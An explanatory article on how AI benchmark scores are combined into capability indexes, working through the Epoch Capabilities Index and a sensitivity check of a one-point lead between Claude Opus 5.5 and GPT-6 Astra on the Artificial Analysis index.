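The test would almost certainly miss a single developer choosing flattering benchmarks for a single release. If one model out of a hundred gained a full unit on its developer's chosen tests, equivalent to nearly two years of progress, the average across all models would rise by only 0.01. Pooling models could also hide differences between groups of developers. For example, Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models optimise more heavily for benchmarks.

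Even a significant gap would have been hard to interpret, because the two groups of benchmarks test different skills. The reported group includes software repair, advanced mathematics and operating a computer, while the unreported group includes a factory-building game, computer-aided design and story writing. Models might do better on the reported group because developers think those skills are more useful and work harder on them. Training for one group can also improve scores on the other. OSWorld, from the reported group, and OSUniverse, which no developer had reported, both test computer use, so training for one probably helps with the other and narrows the measured gap.

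The null result is therefore weak evidence that developers choose their benchmarks fairly, though it doesn't justify accusing them of choosing unfairly. A sharper test would compare, for each release, how far the model beat its predicted scores on the benchmarks its developer highlighted with how far it beat them on the benchmarks other developers were highlighting at the time. The lists that Baack and colleagues collected would supply half of the data.

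### Whether one number is enough

All of these estimates assume that a model has the same capability in coding, chemistry and map reading. Ho and colleagues say that this isn't true, and that they wanted to see how well the simplest version of the method would work.

On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula's predictions had an average R² of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. The estimated capabilities also predicted how long a task models could complete in METR's tests, with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for 18 individual benchmarks. Epoch AI separately found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

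These correlations partly reflect the range of models compared. Almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019, so scores on different tests will correlate strongly in a collection that includes both. The leading models of a single season, which buyers usually choose among, are much closer together, so differences in what they are good at matter more.

Ho and colleagues found such differences in their own prediction errors. On SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

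Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a second dimension in benchmark scores using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation. The first component had positive weights on all the main benchmarks and captured about half of the variation. Models scored highly on the second if they were better at agentic tasks than at vision and advanced mathematics, relative to other models, and the top five were all versions of Claude. This second component was only borderline significant. Many scores were missing, and the analysis filled them in from similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

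The article offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task, so raising it improves a model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The article treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

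The choice of benchmarks matters far more in the contingent world, where developers have to work on each ability separately. A model's average score then also depends on how well the chosen tests match its developer's priorities. If one ability instead drives performance on all the tests, any reasonable set of them will rank the models in about the same order, and leaving some out mostly adds noise.

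Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes how the first two work. They keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then estimate the models' capabilities again from the scores in one field. In September 2026, Epoch AI's Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee reported these results for the two leading models:

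| Model | General index | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Astra leads by two points on the general index, but Fable leads by three in software engineering. The general index does not show that reversal, and either model could rank first depending on the mix of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same strength in software engineering across most generations of Anthropic's Claude, though the weakness in mathematics may be shrinking.

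### The Epoch Capabilities Index now

The general index still gives each model a single capability score. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for the other 14. Those 14 are mostly old tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag, which help place older models on the scale.

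Epoch AI's *FAQ* accepts that developers may have cherry-picked the scores they report. It responds that Epoch AI's own runs and the independent leaderboards include results whether or not they flatter the model. This limits the bias from unreported results, but it doesn't make the list of 59 neutral. The *FAQ* also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very good in its field.

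Before fitting the formula, Epoch AI rescales scores on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. It also corrects for known errors in a benchmark, because a faulty answer key prevents a model that answers every question correctly from scoring 100%. The first version of FrontierMath needed a large correction, since 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers had errors.

If a model has several scores on a benchmark, for example at different effort settings, only the highest counts. That gives a slight advantage to models that have been tested more often. If four results differ only by noise, the highest is, on average, about one standard deviation too high.

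Overlapping benchmarks can still count the same skill more than once. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. The current list includes two editions of ARC-AGI and two of OSWorld. The editions of each benchmark differ in difficulty but probably measure much the same abilities.

In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. It reports the average of each model's plausible capability values with a 90% interval. The new version also assumes that scores vary less near 0% and 100%, so near-ceiling results count for more than before. A test on which a model scores 50% now has roughly four or five times the weight of a similar test on which it scores 95%, instead of 28 times. A model needs at least four scores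 between 10% and 90% to qualify for the index.

Epoch AI now fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, instead of using an anchor benchmark. It estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 is worth about seven weeks of progress. The 0.12-unit gap between reported and unreported benchmarks is roughly 3 points on this scale, which would be enough to reverse a two-point lead if one model had the full advantage and its rival had none.

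## How to check an averaged comparison for skew, worked on two leading models of late 2026

On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index with 58 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was second with 57. Artificial Analysis publishes the weights and many of the scores, so readers can use a calculator to work out which tests produce the lead, which changes to the list of tests would remove it, and whether luck could explain it.

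### Where the one-point lead comes from

Artificial Analysis stated both models' scores on four of the nine tests in the text of its announcement and named the best model on each of the others. A test's contribution to the lead is its weight multiplied by the gap between the two scores:

| Test | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Astra | Best score by any model | Added to Opus's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
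| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46 | 42 | 46 (Opus 5.5) | +0.6 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59 | 63 | 63 (Astra) | −0.6 |
| CritPt v2 hard subset | 10% | 61 | 72 | 72 (Astra) | −1.1 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68 | 64 | 68 (Opus 5.5) | +0.4 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | | | 65.6 (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | | | 48 on its own scale (Opus 5.5) | |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | | | 67 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | |
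| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | | | 78 (Gemini 4 Argon) | |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | | | 33 (Muse Wonder Full) | |
| The last five tests together | 50% | | | | about +1.7 |

The first four tests have half of the weight and together put Astra 0.7 points ahead in the overall average. To lead by 1 point overall, Opus must therefore gain about 1.7 points from the other five, which takes an average lead of about 3.4 points on those tests.

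Rounding makes this estimate rough. With totals of 58 and 57, the true lead could be anywhere from 0 to 2 points, and rounding in the four pairs of scores can add an error of up to half a point. So the other five tests could contribute anywhere from 0.2 to 3.2 points to the lead.

Astra's CritPt score of 72% came from a run at high effort, while its index score of 57 is for maximum effort. Since 72% was the best result of any model, Astra can't have done better at maximum effort, but it may have done worse. Each percentage point lower would reduce the contribution needed from the other five tests by 0.1 points. At 68%, for example, they would need to contribute 1.3 points.

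AA-Omniscience could account for much of the remainder. Accuracy on its factual questions has 10% of the index's weight, and another 5% rewards a low hallucination rate. This rate is the share of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly that it answers wrongly instead of declining. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts it at 59% for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose the older Astra had the same rate, and Opus answered 60% of the questions correctly. Opus's score of 48 on the test's own scale (correct answers minus wrong ones) would then mean 12% wrong answers and a hallucination rate of 30%. The 29-point difference would add almost 1.5 points to Opus's lead on the index. Both suppositions may be wrong, but a modest difference in how often the models decline to answer when they don't have the correct answer is enough to decide first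 place.

The headline also compares the models at unequal cost. At maximum effort, Opus cost $10.04 per task and Astra $6.24. Opus scored only 35 at low effort, so the winner could easily have been different at equal cost.

### Changing the weights and the list

Science has 25% of the weight. Keeping the 15-to-10 ratio between its two tests, Opus averages 59.8 in science and Astra 66.6, so Astra leads by 6.8 points. Opus's one-point lead overall then requires a lead of 3.6 points across the other three categories. If science has weight w and the others share the rest in their present proportions, the result is

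Opus's lead = 3.6 × (1 − w) − 6.8 × w

The lead reaches zero when w is about 35%. Because the totals are rounded, the true turning point could be anywhere from 25% to 42%, and a lower CritPt score for Astra at maximum effort would raise it. A research laboratory could reasonably give science 35% or more, and a software company 10%. This check shows how far a weight must move to change the winner, but not which weight is right.

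A missing subject has a weight of zero, so readers should also check what the list leaves out. Artificial Analysis describes the index as covering reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and programming, but none of the nine tests is devoted to mathematics, which appears only within broader tests such as HLE-Diamond. That omission probably hurts Astra. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that it scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index. If a compiler added a mathematics test with 10% of the weight and reduced the other tests' combined weight to 90%, Astra would take first place if it beat Opus on the new test by more than 9 points.

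The previous version of the index, 4.3.2, shows how the models compare on a different list of tests that Artificial Analysis had recently considered reasonable. Opus also scored 58 on that version, while the company's *All Releases* lists Astra at 53, so the revision cut Opus's lead from about five points to one. The two new tests, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, had no net effect on the lead because their contributions of +0.6 and −0.6 cancel out. The lead shrank because Artificial Analysis dropped three tests, halved the weight of GDP.pdf and revised three others.

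Two other models changed order. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 56 in late September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026). That put it second, three points above Astra's 53. On version 5, Astra is second and Sonnet is no higher than 55. When two sensible lists by one tester give different orders, readers should treat the models as close and look at individual categories.

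### Removing tests one at a time and in groups

A leave-one-out check on a weighted index subtracts one test's contribution from the lead and divides the result by the remaining weight. For example, FrontierCode contributes 0.6 points of Opus's 1.0-point lead, so without it Opus leads by (1.0 − 0.6) / 0.85, or about 0.5 points.

| Test removed | Opus's lead |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 0.5 |
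| HLE-Diamond | 0.7 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 1.9 |
| CritPt v2 hard subset | 2.3 |

None of these removals changes the winner, though removing FrontierCode and HLE-Diamond together would produce a tie. Any other test could change the winner only by contributing more than one point, and the known scores limit where that could happen:

- On AutomationBench-AA, Opus would have to beat Astra by more than 20 points. Astra had scored 68.5% in September and the best score in October was 78%, so that is ruled out.
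- GDP.pdf also requires a 20-point margin. With a best score of 33%, Astra would have had to score below 13%, which seems unlikely.
- Terminal-Bench 4.0 requires a 10-point margin, and so a score below 57% for Astra.
- AA-Briefcase uses Elo ratings, which Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* converts to a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Opus would need to be at least 134 Elo points ahead.

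That leaves AA-Briefcase, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AA-Omniscience as the tests on which Opus's first place might depend.

Removing a whole category at a time is a stricter check. Science reduces Opus's lead by 1.7 points, so knowledge work, coding and general must together add 2.7 to produce its 1-point lead. If any one of them adds more than 1 point, removing it puts Astra ahead. Opus therefore stays ahead whichever category is removed only if each of the three adds between 0.7 and 1.0 points. (If Astra scored 68% on CritPt at maximum effort, the range would widen to 0.3 to 1.0.) If Opus's true lead is below 0.85 points, removing at least one of the categories must put Astra ahead. The totals and the science scores show that Opus's first place probably depends on a single category, but not which one.

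A model's score in one category can also move in the opposite direction from its overall score. GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November, scored two points higher than its predecessor on the Intelligence Index but three points lower on the Coding Agent Index from the same publisher. Someone choosing between the two as a coding agent by the Intelligence Index alone would have picked the one with the lower coding score.

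In the most thorough version of the check, an auditor adds up the contributions in every possible selection of tests and counts how many selections each model wins. Nine tests give 2⁹ − 1, or 511, selections with at least one test. The four tests with scores for both models give 15, of which Astra wins ten and Opus wins four, with one tie. That count is lopsided because Astra is ahead on those four tests overall.

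A full count requires the contributions from all nine tests. If Opus led by the same 3.4 points on each of the other five tests, it would win 359 of the 511 selections, or 70%. If AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience each supplied half of the 1.7 points and the models tied on the other three, Opus would win 67%.

A share of 70% is less impressive than it sounds, because the overall leader always wins between 50% and 100% of the selections. The contributions from any selection and from the tests it leaves out add up to the full lead, so the leader must be ahead on at least one of the two groups. The share also counts a selection of one small test the same as a selection of eight tests. Finally, removing tests can't reveal the effect of a test that was never on the list.

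### Other rules and luck

Opus would probably stay ahead under a different aggregation rule. If the two models are compared by win rate, each wins two of the four tests for which both scores are known, and Opus wins AA-Omniscience on that test's own scale. Opus almost certainly wins AA-Briefcase too. In early September, before Opus 5.5 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that two older Claude models were ahead of Astra on that test, and Anthropic's November table lists Opus 5.5 with an Elo rating of 1800, close to Sonnet's leading 1812. Astra would then need to win all three remaining tests to finish ahead by five to four.

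Astra leads Opus by a total of 7 points on the first four of the nine tests. To stay first under a plain mean, Opus would need an average lead of more than 1.4 points on the other five. Its average lead on those five is about 3.4 points under the index's weights, so it would probably stay first. But a plain mean gives GDP.pdf as much influence as AA-Briefcase, so a bad result for Opus on that small test could reverse the order.

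Agreement between rules means that the winner doesn't depend on one formula. It says nothing about luck, which affects every rule, and several of these tests are small. The table gives the standard error of the gap between the two models in two cases, if a tester reran the same tasks and if it drew new tasks of the same kind:

| Test | Tasks | Attempts per task | Opus's lead | Standard error, same tasks | Standard error, new tasks |
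|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 3 | +4 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 3 | −4 | 4.8 | 8.2 |
| CritPt v2 hard subset | 40 | 5 | −11 | 4.7 | 10.5 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1 | +4 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The figures come from the standard-error formula, using the number of attempts to estimate uncertainty on the same tasks and the number of tasks to estimate it on new ones. Extra attempts reduce the noise between runs, but not the uncertainty from having only 40 problems.

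Weighting and combining these errors gives the index lead a standard error of 1.0 points for the same tasks and 1.9 for new ones, before counting the other five tests. Both figures are upper estimates, because tasks that a model always solves or always fails add no noise on a rerun, and because two models tend to do poorly on the same tasks, which makes the gap between them steadier. If the models' results had a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, the error for new tasks would fall from 1.9 points to 1.3, and a one-point lead would still be well within the range of chance. The HLE-Diamond gap, at 1.9 standard errors, comes closest to clear evidence about either model on new questions, but it accounts for only 0.4 points of the index.

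Small movements like this do happen. By 17 November, Artificial Analysis listed Opus 5.5 at 59 and Astra still at 57, so the lead had doubled to two points without a new version of either model. AA-Briefcase may be the cause, because Elo ratings shift as new models join the comparison. A change of a tenth of a point can also move a rounded total. By then, Claude Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra was second with 62.

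### A ranking that keeps its top and bottom

Some averages pass a leave-one-out check comfortably. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026) compared nine text datasets in *open-sci-ref-0.02* by training small models on each with the same recipe. They ranked the datasets by the average score of the 1.7-billion-parameter models on eleven tests of knowledge and language understanding, then ran a leave-one-out check on the ranking.

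The rank correlation with the full ranking was between 0.90 and 1.00, with a median of 1.00. Six of the eleven removals left the ranking unchanged. The top two datasets, Nemotron-CC-HQ and DCLM, kept their places every time, as did the bottom two.

The size of the leads explains this stability. Nemotron-CC-HQ averaged 64% and DCLM 59%. A five-point average lead over eleven tests adds up to 55 points, so removing one test could change the winner only if Nemotron-CC-HQ led by more than 55 points on it. For Opus and Astra, a lead of 7 to 20 points on the removed test would be enough, depending on the test's weight.

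The middle of the ranking was much less secure. FineWeb-Edu was third and MixtureVitae fourth, but their total scores over the eleven tests were only about 7 points apart. FineWeb-Edu led by 10 points on COPA, a test of cause and effect, and by 12 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a text continues. Removing either test put MixtureVitae third. Removing CommonsenseQA, where MixtureVitae had scored 49% against FineWeb-Edu's 21%, dropped MixtureVitae from fourth to seventh.

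MixtureVitae's rank depended on two tests, CommonsenseQA and MMLU, on which it did unusually well. Nezhurina and colleagues link both results to the instruction and reasoning material in its text. Across all the tests, MixtureVitae trailed FineWeb-Edu by less than a point, but on the nine tests other than those two, it scored 59% to FineWeb-Edu's 64%. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the datasets in the middle form a group whose order depends on the choice of tests. Reporting results like these as a group is better than listing exact places.

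Even the places in the ranking that look secure are so only within limits. Each reduced list shares ten tests with the full one, so a high correlation is expected, especially when the datasets differ widely in quality. The suite is mostly in English and has no tests of code or long documents. Nezhurina and colleagues also point out that their check doesn't measure luck in the test questions or in the training runs. The check can show that the ranking doesn't depend on any single test, but a different kind of test could still overturn it.

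### Finding tests that measure the same thing

Removing tests in groups works only if the auditor knows which tests belong together. Test names and formats are an unreliable guide. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science both have a model work by typing commands, but Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the first with 67% and trails Astra on the second, 34% to 63%. Correlations between test scores are better evidence. To find them, the auditor makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then measures how closely each pair of columns rises and falls together.

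Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, found that benchmark scores overlap heavily. For 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, two underlying dimensions captured 90% of the variation in scores. For 118 models on 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards, eight dimensions captured the same share. An average of 114 benchmarks can therefore contain far fewer than 114 independent pieces of evidence.

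Smola recommends choosing tests with a method called facility location, named after the problem of placing a few warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. Each test counts as covered to the extent that it correlates with its closest match among the chosen tests, and a chosen test covers itself completely. (Negative correlations count as zero.) The method starts with the test that gives the most total coverage and keeps adding whichever test raises the total most. An invented example with four tests shows how this exposes duplicates:

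| Correlation | Chinese exam 1 | Chinese exam 2 | English knowledge | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese exam 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Chinese exam 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| English knowledge | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Software repair | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The first Chinese exam has the highest row total, 2.95, so it goes in first. It covers only 0.40 of software repair, so adding software repair next gains 0.60. English knowledge comes third and gains 0.40. The second Chinese exam comes last and gains 0.05, because the first covers almost all of it. An auditor who finds a gain that small should give the two exams the combined weight of one test and see whether the winner changes.

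Choosing tests one at a time in this way always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage, because each added test contributes less as the selection grows (a property called submodularity). Smola used the chosen tests to predict models' scores on the other tests in eleven tables of public results. Facility location was never significantly worse than two methods that pick the most informative tests or than three simple baselines, and it was significantly better than each in about half to two thirds of the comparisons. One of the information-based methods tends to pick tests that resemble no others, so its choices represent the rest of the list poorly.

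Estimating the correlation between two benchmarks well requires many models with scores on both. One of Smola's tables, compiled from papers and developers' documents, covers 83 models and 49 benchmarks, but only a third of it is filled in, which leaves too few shared scores for good estimates. When scores are scarce, an auditor can instead compare measurable features of the tests, as Gusev and Zaytsev did.

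Neither approach can correct a biased list, because both aim to reproduce the results of the full collection. If the collection has forty English tests and one Chinese test, a selection that reproduces its results will also overweight English. A high correlation between two tests across hundreds of models also doesn't guarantee that they agree on the best two. The two Chinese exam suites in DeepSeek's 2024 table did agree on the leading models, and it is worth checking this directly for any pair of tests before merging them.

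### Checks for a developer's own table

A developer's launch table needs different checks, because the developer chose the tests after building the model and often after seeing the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls Opus "the new leading model". Both companies can point to real results, so these autumn announcements don't settle which model is better. OpenAI's main charts cover science, abstract puzzles, mathematics, command-line work and business tasks, while Anthropic emphasises coding and knowledge work.

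Readers can start by listing the tests that several rivals published at about the same time and marking the ones missing from the table. If one model leads by L points in a plain mean of n tests, adding the missing tests would change the winner only if they favoured the rival by more than n × L points in total. With a two-point lead over ten tests, the rival would have to win a single missing test by more than 20 points to overtake the leader, but winning three missing tests by 7 points each would be enough.

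Readers can also compare the tests with those in the developer's previous announcement and look up the best score so far on each one that has been dropped. Saturation is a good explanation if the leading models had reached the ceiling, but a poor one if they had solved only half of the tasks. Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench, so it would not be surprising if the next table left out all three. If a test disappears just after a rival takes a large lead on it, readers can search the system card for the missing score.

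If a table has blank cells, a reader should average only the rows where both models have scores, and count those rows. Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2 had fourteen tests but only seven scores for Gemini, so half the tests could not be used to compare those two models. Some blanks have innocent causes. OpenAI's September announcement could not have included Opus 5.5, which came out later that month, and a rival's model may not accept the images or tools that a test requires. It would be a mistake to count a blank as a loss, or to average each model over all its available scores.

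Checking for language skew takes more work because headings can mislead, as they did in DeepSeek's 2024 table. Readers should look up the language of each test's questions, compute a separate mean for each language, and find the language weighting at which the models' order changes. If neither the developer nor the tests' own papers state the languages, readers can't tell whether the average applies to work in English, Chinese or another language.

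Finally, readers can use independent reruns to check a developer's headline claim as well as its numbers. Artificial Analysis runs three of the five tests in OpenAI's main charts, one of them in its own version. In October, Astra still led on Terminal-Bench-Science with 63%, but Kimi K3.1 Pro led on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Gemini 4 Argon led on AutomationBench-AA, where Astra had been first in September. The reruns only partly supported Anthropic's emphasis on coding and knowledge work for Opus. Opus came first on FrontierCode but not on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet 5.5 beat it on AA-Briefcase.

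Outside testers are most useful when they run tests the developer left out. But they rarely have access to a company's private tests, and many run only the few benchmarks they consider important. If most rows in a developer's table have no outside result, readers can still use the table to learn what the developer thinks the model is good at, but they should not average its scores.
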